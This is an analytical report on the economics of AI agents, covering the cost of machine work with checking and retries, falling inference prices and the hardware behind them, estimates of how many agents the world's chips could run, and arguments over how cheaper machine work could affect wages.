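Zeinali and colleagues leave the cost of expert review out of the machine's cost, and say that future studies of real deployments could estimate it. GDPval's figure of 27% allows a rough correction, assuming that the tasks GLM 5.2 failed were about as long as the ones it passed. In software development, a successful result was worth $235, so checking would cost 27% of that, or about $63 per task, and reduce the net value from $186 to $123. In office and administrative work, a successful result was worth $71, so checking would cost about $19 and reduce the net value from $24 to $5.

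The study also shows a weakness in the cost formula. Dividing by the chance of acceptance assumes that a new attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, but some tasks are too hard for the model. GLM 5.2 succeeded on about 58% of tasks, weighted by occupation as in the study. If every task had that chance, a second attempt would raise the total value of its work by 42%. Zeinali and colleagues found a rise of only 16%, from $74.19 to $85.75.

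When repeated attempts don't help, the accountant has to do the failed reports herself. The formula then becomes:

cost = attempt + checking + chance of failure × person's cost + chance of acceptance × expected cost of missed errors

$6 + $30 + 0.4 × $180 + 0.6 × $10 = $114

The monthly report therefore costs between $70 and $114, depending on how often a second attempt succeeds after the first fails. Both figures are below $180, but a firm that budgets $70 may have to spend more.

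### Experts who use AI

Most of the study's figures compare a machine working alone with a person working alone. Zeinali and colleagues had a second group of experts do the same tasks with help from Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.7. These experts took 23% less time on average, and GLM 5.2 matched their work only about half as often as it matched the work of experts without help. Compared with the assisted experts, GLM 5.2's net value per joule was 70% lower, at $50 per megajoule instead of $168, and the time it saved per joule was 65% lower.

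GLM 5.2's work, cost and energy use were the same in both comparisons. A little over half of the fall in value came from the higher quality it had to match, and the rest from replacing fewer hours of work. Different people did the assisted and unassisted tasks, so differences in skill may also have contributed to the fall.

The same change nearly removes the machine's cost advantage in the monthly report. If AI saves the accountant 23% of her time, her report costs $139 plus a little for tokens. If she also holds the agent to the new standard and accepts only 30% of its attempts, its report costs $130. Using the agent then saves $9 instead of $110, even though the agent itself hasn't changed.

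AI still has an advantage in speed. On the tasks where GLM 5.2 matched an assisted expert, it finished in 84% less time. A stronger model might also match the assisted experts more often, since the experts used different models from the open ones they competed with.

### The falling price of a fixed level of performance

Roodman (2026), working with Luke Emberson at Epoch AI, estimated in *The plunging price of thought* that the price of getting a given result from a model has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. At that rate, the price falls 13-fold in a year, to about 8% (0.53^4) of what it was.

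The estimate uses five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. For each test score, the researchers looked for the cheapest way to reach it at different dates. They counted all the tokens that a model used, so a model with a low price per token that wrote ten times as many would not appear cheaper than it was.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) compares the price of answering questions on a multiple-choice science exam. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004 a question, a price more than 700 times lower. The price fell by a factor of 7 to 10 a year on game-based puzzles and 16 to 19 a year on mathematics.

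The price of a given level of performance falls more slowly as that level gets older. At first it falls 75-fold a year, but two years later it falls only 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest this is because companies can briefly charge extra for a new capability before competitors catch up. Applying the 13-fold rate for ten years to a task that machines can already do would therefore probably overstate the fall in price.

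Other estimates differ, partly because they measure different things. An earlier Epoch AI analysis used the price per token and found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) counted the tokens each model used and found that prices fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025 for models that offered the best performance for their price. Across all models, the fall was almost half as fast.

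Companies can also tune a model to do well on popular tests. The Epoch AI report calls this "benchmark-maxxing", according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. A cheap model that matches o3 on science questions may still be worse at sorting out a client's receipts. Prices can also fall because investors are covering a company's losses, as a commenter on Roodman and Bye's article pointed out.

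The price businesses pay per token has fallen more slowly than the test results suggest. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports figures from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. The average price fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to 68 cents by September, equivalent to about a threefold drop per year. Part of that drop came from customers switching to simpler models. A firm that switches to a newer, better model may pay the same or more per token but get better work.

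### Hardware's share of the fall

Epoch AI's estimate that chips deliver 49% more performance per dollar each year explains only a small part of a 13-fold fall. The causes multiply:

1.49 × 8.7 ≈ 13

Better hardware makes the result 1.49 times cheaper, and everything else makes it another 8.7 times cheaper. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so that the shares add up to 100%:

log(1.49) / log(13) ≈ 16%

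Hardware's share is therefore about a sixth. But this uses peak arithmetic, which understates how much new chips have helped agents. By Li's estimate for Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year while its 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6 times. If performance per dollar benefited in the same proportion, the yearly gain from hardware would be:

1.49 × 4.6 / 2.6 ≈ 2.64

The share also depends on which estimate of the price fall the forecaster uses:

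| Yearly fall in price | Hardware's share, using peak arithmetic | Hardware's share, using agent capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | 16% | 38% |
| 10-fold | 17% | 42% |
| 5-fold | 25% | 60% |

The last column is probably too high for a long-run forecast. It relies on a single year in which Nvidia's Blackwell chips brought an unusually large improvement. It also measures agents that keep rereading long texts, whereas most of the price estimates come from tests with much shorter questions. A share between a sixth and a quarter is more reasonable for those tests. Nobody has yet measured a comparable fall in price for agents.

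The remaining factor of 8.7 reflects changes in profit margins as well as better software. To separate the two, Gundlach and colleagues looked at models with downloadable weights. Any company can run and sell these models, so competition leaves little room for a markup. After removing the gain from cheaper hardware, they attributed a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms. On the same logarithmic scale, that is about half to two-thirds of their total.

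These shares show where the savings appear, but hardware also helps to create the software. Developers often use a large model's answers to train a small one that is much cheaper to run. The saving counts as software, but training the large model takes an enormous number of chips. If chips stopped improving, software progress might slow too, which would mean hardware contributes more than the table suggests.

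Even a 13-fold fall in token prices would cut the cost of the monthly report only from $70 to $61, and better chips alone would cut it to about $67. Another commenter on Roodman and Bye's article similarly predicted that the full cost of open-ended work, including retries and human approval, would fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year.

Cheaper tokens could still save more money indirectly. Suppose the company spent another $6 per attempt on a second model to look for errors, and this halved the accountant's checking time. The report would then cost $55, below $70. This works only if the second model catches real errors, because otherwise the accountant still has to look for them.

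### Whether the best results are getting more expensive

A given result gets cheaper over time, but the newest models can also cost far more to run on each task. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that the cost of the best available performance may be rising quickly. He estimates that in seven years models grew 4,000 times larger and came to use about 100,000 times as many tokens per task.

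A higher cost per task doesn't put machines at a disadvantage if the tasks have grown longer at the same rate, since a person also charges more for a longer job. Ord therefore calculates an hourly cost. He takes the price of running a model on a task at its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and divides that price by the hours a person would need for the same task.

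Ord read these costs from a METR chart that shows how the length of task each model can manage grows with spending. Extra spending helps a lot at first, but beyond a point he calls the sweet spot, each extra dollar buys less. At their sweet spots, the models cost between 40 cents and $40 for work that would take a person an hour, compared with $120 for a software engineer. But GPT-5's cost rose from about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3's reached $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half.

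The cost formula makes the longer tasks look even worse, because half the attempts fail. For GPT-5, leaving out the checking:

- 45-minute task: 0.75 × $13 / 0.5 ≈ $20, compared with $90 for the engineer
- two-hour task: 2 × $120 / 0.5 = $480, compared with $240 for the engineer

GPT-5 was therefore much cheaper than a person on the shorter task and twice as expensive on the longer one. Ord concludes that headline time horizons partly reflect high spending, and that practical use will fall further behind them. He calls his evidence moderate. The chart covers few models, and METR's prices for OpenAI's reasoning models were estimates that may have been several times too high.

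Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern with better price data. The cost of running the leading models on their tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned at greater length. Higher spending was associated with about half of the improvement over time on the science exam, but with much less of the improvement on mathematics and programming.

The main reply is that high costs don't last. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that Ord looked only at models that were the best available at release, so his comparison misses how the cost of the same performance later falls. For example, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about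 threefold.

That article also says the fall may slow. Very small models may never be good general agents, and small models trained on a larger model's answers tend to be less reliable outside tests.

Both arguments can be right, since they describe different moments in the life of a capability. A task may be too expensive to automate when a model first manages it and become affordable later. The wait is roughly:

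years = log(machine's cost / person's cost) / log(yearly fall in price)

GPT-5's two-hour tasks cost twice as much as the engineer. If the machine's cost fell by a factor of 5 to 13 a year, it would match the engineer's in three to five months. If a task cost 100 times as much by machine as by person, closing the gap would take about two to three years. It would take more than eleven years if the savings came only from better chips, which lower the cost by a factor of 1.49 a year. Checking the work adds to the wait, because it doesn't get cheaper as token prices fall.

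Ord's concern remains if each year's new capabilities start out further above human cost than the last year's. If the starting cost relative to a person's tripled every year, with prices falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, the wait for a new capability to match human cost would get six to eight months longer each year. The most advanced models would then show, further in advance each year, what firms could later afford to automate.

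Total spending on AI can rise even as prices fall. According to the Los Angeles Times' *With token prices collapsing and regulation rising, AI’s pricing power looks fragile* (2026), token prices have fallen more than 90% since 2023, yet total spending roughly doubled in a year. Roytburg reports that the heaviest-spending 1% of Ramp's customers pay about $7,200 a month for AI per employee. That would buy 120 hours of the accountant's time, so these firms need large gains from AI to justify the cost.

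The Remote Labor Index gives a rough idea of how quickly expensive work can become affordable. Its freelance projects had an average value of about $600. Claude Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project and passed 15.8%, so each accepted project could have cost as much as $949 in tokens, well above the freelancer's price. If Fable 5.2 had the same budget, its 41.3% pass rate would lower the maximum to $363. The higher pass rate would have cut that maximum by more than 60% in a few months, without any change in the price of tokens or chips.

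## Count the machine workers the available chips could run

An agent that does an accountant's work equally well for less money still needs chips to run on, and other customers may already be using them. In the first months of 2026, the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30%, and Anthropic cut its customers' usage limits at busy times. A forecaster therefore has to estimate how many agents the world's chips could run and how much work those agents would finish.

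### How many chips there are

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Buyers take time to install chips, so about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

The computing capacity sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT set off a rush for Nvidia's H100. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips appear in the sales figures.

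Sales and the total stock grow at different rates. The stock tripled in 2025, so about 13.3 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were sales from that year. If sales grow 2.5 times in 2026:

13.3 million × 2.5 ≈ 33 million sold in 2026

20 million + 33 million = 53 million in total

The stock would then have grown about 2.65 times in a year, close to the 2.6 times Li measured for the year to mid-2026.

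Many of these chips don't run agents. In mid-2025, Meta was using around half of its chips to choose posts and adverts for its users. Epoch AI thinks the five developers with the most computing power, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, together used less than half of the world's running capacity at the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 10% to 15% of the world's running capacity.

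### Dividing computing power by the brain's

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run on the tasks its models could already do. It assumed that OpenAI used 44% of its chips for inference and the rest for training and experiments. That left about 480,000 H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI expected to do about 10^25 FLOP a day. With 86,400 seconds in a day and 10^15 FLOP/s for a brain, Carlsmith's central estimate:

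10^25 / (86,400 × 10^15) ≈ 116,000 brains

This calculation assumes the chips reach only 5% to 30% of their peak speed in practice. At the H100's peak 8-bit speed, the same chips would match nearly a million brains. The calculation also compares the chips with brains that work around the clock. Comparing them with people who work eight-hour shifts would triple the count to about 350,000.

The uncertainty about how much computation the brain performs is much larger. If matching one brain takes 10^13 FLOP/s, OpenAI's chips could run about 12 million machine workers, but if it takes 10^17, they could run only about 1,200. Even a perfect estimate for the brain would be a poor guide to how much computation today's agents need, because a language model can write a usable report with far less computation than a brain performs in the same number of working hours.

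### Dividing tokens by what a worker would need

Epoch AI's main method starts with the number of tokens OpenAI's models produce each day. At 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token for GPT-5, 10^25 FLOP a day is enough for very roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens. Usage figures lead to a similar estimate. ChatGPT handled about 4 billion messages a day, which at 4,000 tokens each is 16 trillion tokens. Adding 25% for businesses that connect their own software to the models brings the total to 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two approaches and got a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

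It then needed the number of tokens in a day's work. One way to get this is from the speed of human thought, which Epoch AI puts at 380 words a minute. At three-quarters of a word per token, an eight-hour day comes to:

380 × 60 × 8 / 0.75 ≈ 240,000 tokens

19 trillion / 240,000 ≈ 80 million workers

This assumes that GPT-5 gets as much done per token as a person does with the same amount of thought, but results from METR's software tasks suggest it doesn't. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million tokens on work that takes a person an hour, which is equivalent to 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by those amounts gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI's combined estimate has a median of 7 million workers and a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

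The median is about 60 times the brain-based count for the same chips. Even at 8 million tokens a day and 600 billion operations per token, a digital worker needs about 5 × 10^18 FLOP a day, roughly a sixth of what a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would do in eight hours. At 240,000 tokens a day, the brain would do at least 200 times as much as the digital worker.

Token counts can mislead because agents reread the same text. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that saved text that agents reread makes up more than 85% of the tokens they use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. A forecaster who counts those tokens in the supply but not in each worker's daily use will overestimate the number of workers more than sixfold.

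The length of the text that comes with each request also affects how many new tokens a chip can write. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) modelled the Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's computing capacity, all running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights. They could write 20 billion tokens a second if each request came with 8,000 tokens of text, but only 500 million if it came with 128,000. At 8 million tokens per worker per day, that is enough for 216 million workers in the first case and 5.4 million in the second. The lower number is probably too low for agents, because the estimate assumes that the chips process all the text afresh for every request, whereas a real agent's chips keep most of what they have already processed.

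### Dividing memory by what an agent occupies

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, start from the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory beside the processor in an accelerator, because shortages of HBM limit how many accelerators manufacturers can build. They use projected HBM shipments for 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many GB300-class chips the industry could make, then use test results to estimate how many agents those chips could serve.

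The answer is 33 to 171 million agents at once using the most capable models, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, or billions using efficient open models. An invented example shows why the choice of model matters so much. A rack of 72 GB300s has about 20,700 billion bytes of memory. Suppose a leading model has 5,000 billion one-byte weights and each agent's saved text takes up 50 billion bytes:

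(20,700 − 5,000) / 50 = 314 agents, or about 4 per chip

A smaller model might have 200 billion weights and need 5 billion bytes per agent:

(20,700 − 200) / 5 = 4,100 agents, or about 57 per chip

Most of the difference comes from the saved text, because all the agents in the rack share one copy of the weights. *Heterogeneous Computing* points out that memory can fill up while a chip still has spare arithmetic capacity and memory bandwidth. A count based on FLOP/s would miss this limit.

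| Method | Chips counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brain's computing power | OpenAI's inference chips, 2025 | 116,000 brains, running all day |
| Tokens, at the speed of human thought | OpenAI's inference chips, 2025 | 80 million eight-hour workers |
| Tokens, from METR's tasks | OpenAI's inference chips, 2025 | 2.4 to 24 million eight-hour workers |
| Memory, leading models | All chips built with HBM shipped 2025–2027 | 33 to 171 million agents at once |
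| Memory, efficient open models | All chips built with HBM shipped 2025–2027 | Billions of agents at once |

The results are hard to compare because the methods cover different chips. If all 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 had run models the way OpenAI's chips did, the brain method would give about 5 million machine workers and the median of the token method would be about 290 million.

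### From agents to full-time workers

An agent that is running isn't the same as a full-time employee. The conversion is:

full-time workers = agents × share of chips used for inference × (agent's hours / person's hours) × speed × share of attempts accepted

The example below uses 75 million agents, near the middle of Li and Bye's range on a logarithmic scale. Suppose companies use 44% of the chips for inference, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI, and keep the rest for training and research. The agents are busy 60% of the time, or 5,256 hours a year, while a full-time employee works about 1,800. Clients accept 41.3% of the results, Claude Fable 5.2's score on the Remote Labor Index. If an agent takes as long over each job as a person does:

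75 million × 0.44 × (5,256 / 1,800) × 1 × 0.413 ≈ 40 million workers

Speed is the hardest number to choose. GLM 5.2 took an average of 22.7 minutes on GDPval tasks that took experts 404 minutes, so it was almost 18 times as fast. But 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) says that agents are no faster than people, and may be slower, when they click through ordinary desktop software. On OSWorld, a test of this kind of work, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about as often as people (72.7% against 72.4%), but agents need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps.

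| Agents at once | Workers, at a person's speed | Workers, at 18 times a person's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 33 million | 18 million | 310 million |
| 75 million | 40 million | 710 million |
| 171 million | 91 million | 1.6 billion |

The world has very roughly a billion office workers, counting everyone who works mainly with information. 01.me's comparison implies about 970 million, since it puts 6.8 million digital employees at 0.7% of the human total. In the middle row, the chips could do the work of 4% of these office workers if agents work at a person's speed, and 71% if they work 18 times as fast. A forecaster could narrow this range by timing agents on the work in question, because speed affects this estimate more than the number of chips does.

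The 71% figure also depends on agents being able to attempt everything office workers do, and on someone checking the results. GDPval's experts took 27% as long to review a task as to do it. If people reviewed every attempt at that rate, including the failures, 710 million machine workers would need about 460 million full-time human checkers. Unless checking became much quicker, a shortage of checkers would limit the machines' work long before chip capacity did.

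It is easy to count speed twice. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* describes a scenario in which a leading company runs about a million copies of a model at 50 times human thinking speed. The copies would do as much thinking as 50 million people. Multiplying by speed is right in this case because the million is the number of copies running at once. It would be wrong for Epoch AI's 7 million, because that figure is calculated from the number of tokens, which is already higher for faster chips.

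### Memory and packaging

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging as the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025. Advanced packaging means mounting the processor and its stacks of memory close together on one base, with very fine wiring between them. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of the big chip designers' spending on components in early 2024 to 63% by the end of 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15%.

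The memory shortage will probably last for years. TechSpot's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* reports that analysts expect supply to cover about 60% of HBM demand by the end of 2027. It also reports that the chairman of SK Group, whose subsidiary SK Hynix is a leading producer, expects shortages through 2030. A new memory factory costs $15 billion to $20 billion and typically takes several years to start production, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*.

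Supply can still grow during a shortage, which means only that buyers want more than they can get. Li and Bye started from projected shipments, so their count already includes the memory limit. Taking 40% off their number to allow for the shortage would count the shortage twice.

The bottleneck may also change. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel predicts that by 2030 the main limit will be ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the finest patterns on chips.

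### Electricity and construction

OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, which works out at about 1.1 kilowatts for each of its 1.7 million H100-equivalents. At that rate, the 33 million H100-equivalents sold in 2026 would need about 37 gigawatts, or about 26 gigawatts if the new chips are 40% more efficient. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts AI's current total power demand at tens of gigawatts, similar to that of the state of New York. The chips' power ratings add up to only about half the real demand, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

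Patel doesn't expect power to hold back growth in the United States. Construction is more likely to delay the chips than to stop them, since a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. The delays could get longer as projects grow. Epoch AI calculated that if each tenfold increase in a company's computing capacity added a year to the time needed for the next one, a cluster otherwise ready around 2030 would arrive around 2035.

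### Finance after the fall in AI shares

Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is as much as $740 billion, well above the $600 billion that SemiAnalysis had forecast for the same four companies earlier in the year. In June, Epoch AI found that capital spending by these companies and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. The companies would then have to borrow or draw on savings to keep increasing their spending.

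Shares tied to AI fell sharply that autumn, and Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing and about what the spending would earn. If money gets harder to raise, the supply of chips will grow more slowly. The effect is easy to estimate from the growth in sales and in price-performance:

2.5 / 1.49 ≈ 1.68

To keep selling 2.5 times as much capacity each year, the industry needs buyers to spend about 68% more each year. Starting from 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, of which 33 million are that year's sales, 2027 might look like this:

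| Spending on chips in 2027 | Capacity sold in 2027 | Total sold by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by 68% | 83 million | 137 million |
| Stays the same | 50 million | 103 million |
| Falls by a third | 33 million | 86 million |

Even if spending fell by a third, the total would grow by more than 60%. A financial crash would therefore greatly slow the growth in machine workers without reducing their number, unless operators shut down data centres that no longer earned enough to cover their running costs. The table assumes that price-performance keeps improving at 49% a year, which expensive memory could prevent.

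Leading developers could also increase their computing power for a while by taking chips from other uses. OpenAI and Anthropic had 15% to 20% of the world's running capacity at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and grew a third faster than the total each year, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the total. Epoch AI calculates that for their computing power to keep growing fourfold a year, capital spending would then have to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

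### Whether more agents can solve harder problems

Even with enough chips, a million agents may not achieve a million times as much as one. The futurist Ramez Naam argues that running more agents in parallel gets many separate problems solved sooner but adds less and less on a single hard problem. He describes several degrees of diminishing returns. In one of them, output grows as a power of the input:

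output = (number of agents)^a

Doubling the output takes twice as many agents if a is 1, four times as many if a is 0.5, and 1,024 times as many if a is 0.1. Logarithmic returns are worse still in the long run, because each tenfold increase in agents adds the same fixed amount of output. Naam thinks the best evidence from large teams of agents points to logarithmic returns or worse.

He also cites OpenAI, where each researcher's token use rose 124-fold while the number of experiments each ran rose only 1.6-fold. That gives an exponent of about 0.1 in the power formula. But the number of experiments is a rough measure of progress, since the extra tokens may have gone into designing better experiments, and experiments also need their own chips.

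The most impressive example on the other side is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents worked on it at once during an 88-hour run, for a total of up to 880,000 agent-hours, or almost 490 years of full-time work for one person. The result shows that a large team of agents can solve an extremely hard problem, but not that the problem required 10,000 of them. To find out, OpenAI would have to run the same problem with 100 and 1,000 agents.

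Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why research differs from ordinary production. A company that doubles its workers, machines and materials can make at least twice as many goods by doing everything twice. Doubling the number of research teams may not double the discoveries, because two teams can make the same one. Copies of one model tend to share biases, which makes them more likely to try the same ideas. Some steps also have to wait for others, so no number of engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes. Trammell expects better tools for dividing and coordinating the work to raise these limits, but nobody has measured how fast.

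Most paid work is closer to production than to research. If 10,000 small companies need their annual accounts, twice as many agents can do twice as many in a week, because each company's accounts are a separate job. Putting 100 agents on one company's accounts would help very little, because they would all be waiting for the owner to find the same missing receipts. Naam's argument is therefore a poor reason to expect diminishing returns when agents do routine work for many clients.

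It matters more for work that models can't yet do. If an agent can't tell whether a client's explanation is believable, a thousand copies of it may all make the same mistake. Developers would have to improve the model, and extra agents may help least with that kind of research. Naam concedes that the data are thin and that the returns could change. Models have also kept improving quickly so far, whatever the returns to running more copies.

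## Judge whether cheaper machine work displaces people

Even if there are enough chips, and agents can do most of an accountant's work as well as she does and for less money, her firm may keep her or another employer may hire her. Economists disagree about how well such work would pay, and much of the disagreement is about whether computing power will stay scarce.

### Comparative advantage while computing is scarce

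The economics writer Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, accepts for the sake of argument that AI becomes better than people at every task. He still thinks most people could keep well-paid jobs, because of comparative advantage. Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if she gives up less by doing it than others would. In one of his examples, a venture capitalist types faster than his secretary but still hires the secretary, because he would have less time to make deals if he did the typing himself.

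In another example, one unit of computing power produces $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, and a human doctor produces $200. If she would produce only $50 as an engineer (a number added here to complete the sum), the two ways of dividing the work give:

AI as doctor, person as engineer: $1,000 + $50 = $1,050

AI as engineer, person as doctor: $2,000 + $200 = $2,200

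The patient therefore sees the human doctor, although the AI is five times better at medicine.

This works because there is only one unit of computing power. If there were enough units to do all the $2,000 engineering work, the next one would go to medicine. Smith replies that no amount of computing power would make comparative advantage irrelevant. He thinks a society made rich by AI would keep finding more valuable uses for its chips, so using them for anything else would still mean giving up something worth more.

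The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo explains in *We Won't be Missed* (2025) why this may fail. If AI did only engineering and people did only medicine, the number of designs would keep growing while the number of appointments stayed the same. An extra appointment would become more valuable relative to an extra design, until moving chips into medicine became profitable. Comparative advantage, which comes from David Ricardo's work on trade between countries, doesn't require both countries to specialise. A country with far more resources than its partner can make both goods and set their prices.

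Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a wage people can live on. The human doctor does a fifth as much as a unit of computing power, so a clinic could replace an hour of her work with a fifth of a unit. While engineering firms pay $2,000 a unit, replacing her costs $400, so the clinic saves money even if it pays her $200. If chips become plentiful enough that a unit rents for $10, replacing her costs $2. She could still find work at $2 an hour, but she couldn't live on it.

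Smith himself notes that horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things, but the city land and human time they needed became more valuable for other purposes. Demand from AI could likewise raise the price of energy until people couldn't afford food or fuel. Smith thinks this is unlikely, partly because governments would intervene and partly because chip factories are so expensive, with the cost of a new one doubling every four years. But the computing capacity sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year despite those costs.

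Steve Newman argues in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* that the theory's simplifying assumptions fail when AI is very capable. When Smith republished his essay in 2026, he stressed that he had claimed only that good jobs were possible, provided something limits AI that doesn't limit people. He now favours laws to stop data centres from using too much energy and land. Voters may support such limits for other reasons. Casselman (2026) reports in the New York Times article *AI Was Supposed to Come for Our Jobs* that the US midterm elections of November 2026 showed widespread hostility to data centres.

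An ageing chip normally gets cheaper to rent, so rising rents are a good sign that computing power is scarce. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that rents had risen 35% since January 2026 for Nvidia's H100 and 160% for its H200. Buyers were finding profitable uses for chips faster than factories could supply them, as Smith's argument implies.

By December the scarcity was less widespread. The cloud company Nebius rents out its unused chips at prices that can change every 15 minutes, and it can take them back at any time. According to *Nebius Aktie unter Druck* (2026), the H100 averaged $1.34 an hour on these terms over 30 days, compared with a list price of $4.50. Computing power was therefore cheap for work that could be interrupted, including much overnight bookkeeping.

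### Restrepo's ceiling on wages

Restrepo, who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, asks what people would earn if computers could do all work, given enough computing power. He calls the knowledge of how to do this artificial general intelligence (AGI). In his model, an employer never pays a person more than the cost of the computing power that would replace her:

highest hourly wage = rent per chip-hour × chip-hours needed to do an hour of her work

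Some of the accountant's tasks would take a machine more computing power than others. Suppose an H100 could sort an hour's worth of her transactions in a tenth of an hour, but would need eight hours to match one hour of her work judging whether clients' explanations are believable. She would earn most by moving to the second task, because each hour she spends on it saves more computing power. That task would therefore set the upper limit on her pay.

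EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives an H100 rent based on actual deals in mid-October, and a median advertised rent of $3.53. At $2.74, the accountant's ceiling is 8 × $2.74 = $21.92 an hour. If price-performance doubles and rents fall to match, the ceiling halves:

| H100-hours to replace an hour of work | Ceiling at $2.74 | After one doubling | After two doublings |
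|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.74 | $1.37 | $0.69 |
| 8 | $21.92 | $10.96 | $5.48 |
| 14 | $38.36 | $19.18 | $9.59 |
| 100 | $274.00 | $137.00 | $68.50 |

The third row is close to average American pay, which was $38.10 an hour in November 2026 according to Infokava's *Ринок праці США несподівано просів* (2026). If price-performance grows 49% a year, it doubles about every 21 months. At that rate, the accountant's ceiling would fall below the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour within three and a half years.

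But rents don't have to follow the cost of making chips. In 2026 rents rose even though chips improved, and the higher rents raised the ceiling. In Restrepo's model, the value of a unit of computing power falls while machines take over more work, then settles above zero because each additional unit can still produce something useful. Wages also level off while the economy keeps growing, so workers receive a shrinking share of income.

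That share would take a while to shrink. Restrepo measures it by comparing the computing power needed to replace all workers with that of all chips. The world has about 3.5 billion workers. If replacing each took 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, the total would be 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP/s. The 53 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers may have sold by the end of 2026 provide about 5.3 × 10^22, so the stock would have to grow 66-fold. But current models often need far less computing power than a brain to produce usable work, so the chips may match the workers well before the stock grows that much.

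Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn more than before AGI. If they earned less, a few of them could set up a community without AI, work as people used to, and produce more than they had been earning. Total output would then rise, which is impossible if competitive markets already produce as much as they can. The argument covers total wages, so individual workers could still lose a lot. It also assumes that the community can get land and energy, and Restrepo concedes that his reasoning fails if the community has to compete with AI for them. Smith sees the danger of such competition in the example of the horses.

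The need to check a machine's work raises the ceiling. Suppose a checker earns the same hourly wage as the accountant, spends 27% as long checking an attempt as doing the job would take (as in GDPval), and accepts 60% of attempts. If a second attempt is as likely to pass as the first, the machine is cheaper only when her wage is above:

$21.92 / (0.60 − 0.27) ≈ $66 an hour

The accountant keeps the work at $60 an hour. One doubling of price-performance would lower the wage above which the machine is cheaper to about $33, and she would lose the work. If the checker accepted 27% of the machine's attempts or fewer, checking alone would cost at least as much as having her do the job, so better chips could not make the machine cheaper.

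For some work, the ceiling that machine costs put on wages is already far below what anyone earns. GLM 5.2 cost $1.92 per GDPval task, or about 29 cents for each hour of expert time, not counting checking or failed attempts. Employers still pay experts in these occupations because the test's assignments are only part of their jobs. Machine costs won't limit these experts' pay until machines can do the rest.

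### Bottlenecks and temporary premiums

When every step in making a product is essential, a machine that does most of them can make the remaining step more valuable. Suppose a report sells for $100 and takes one hour of calculation and one hour of talking to the client. If machines do the calculation for $1 and few people can do the talking, those people could earn up to $99 an hour. Once machines can also talk to clients for $1, nobody can charge more than $1 for that hour.

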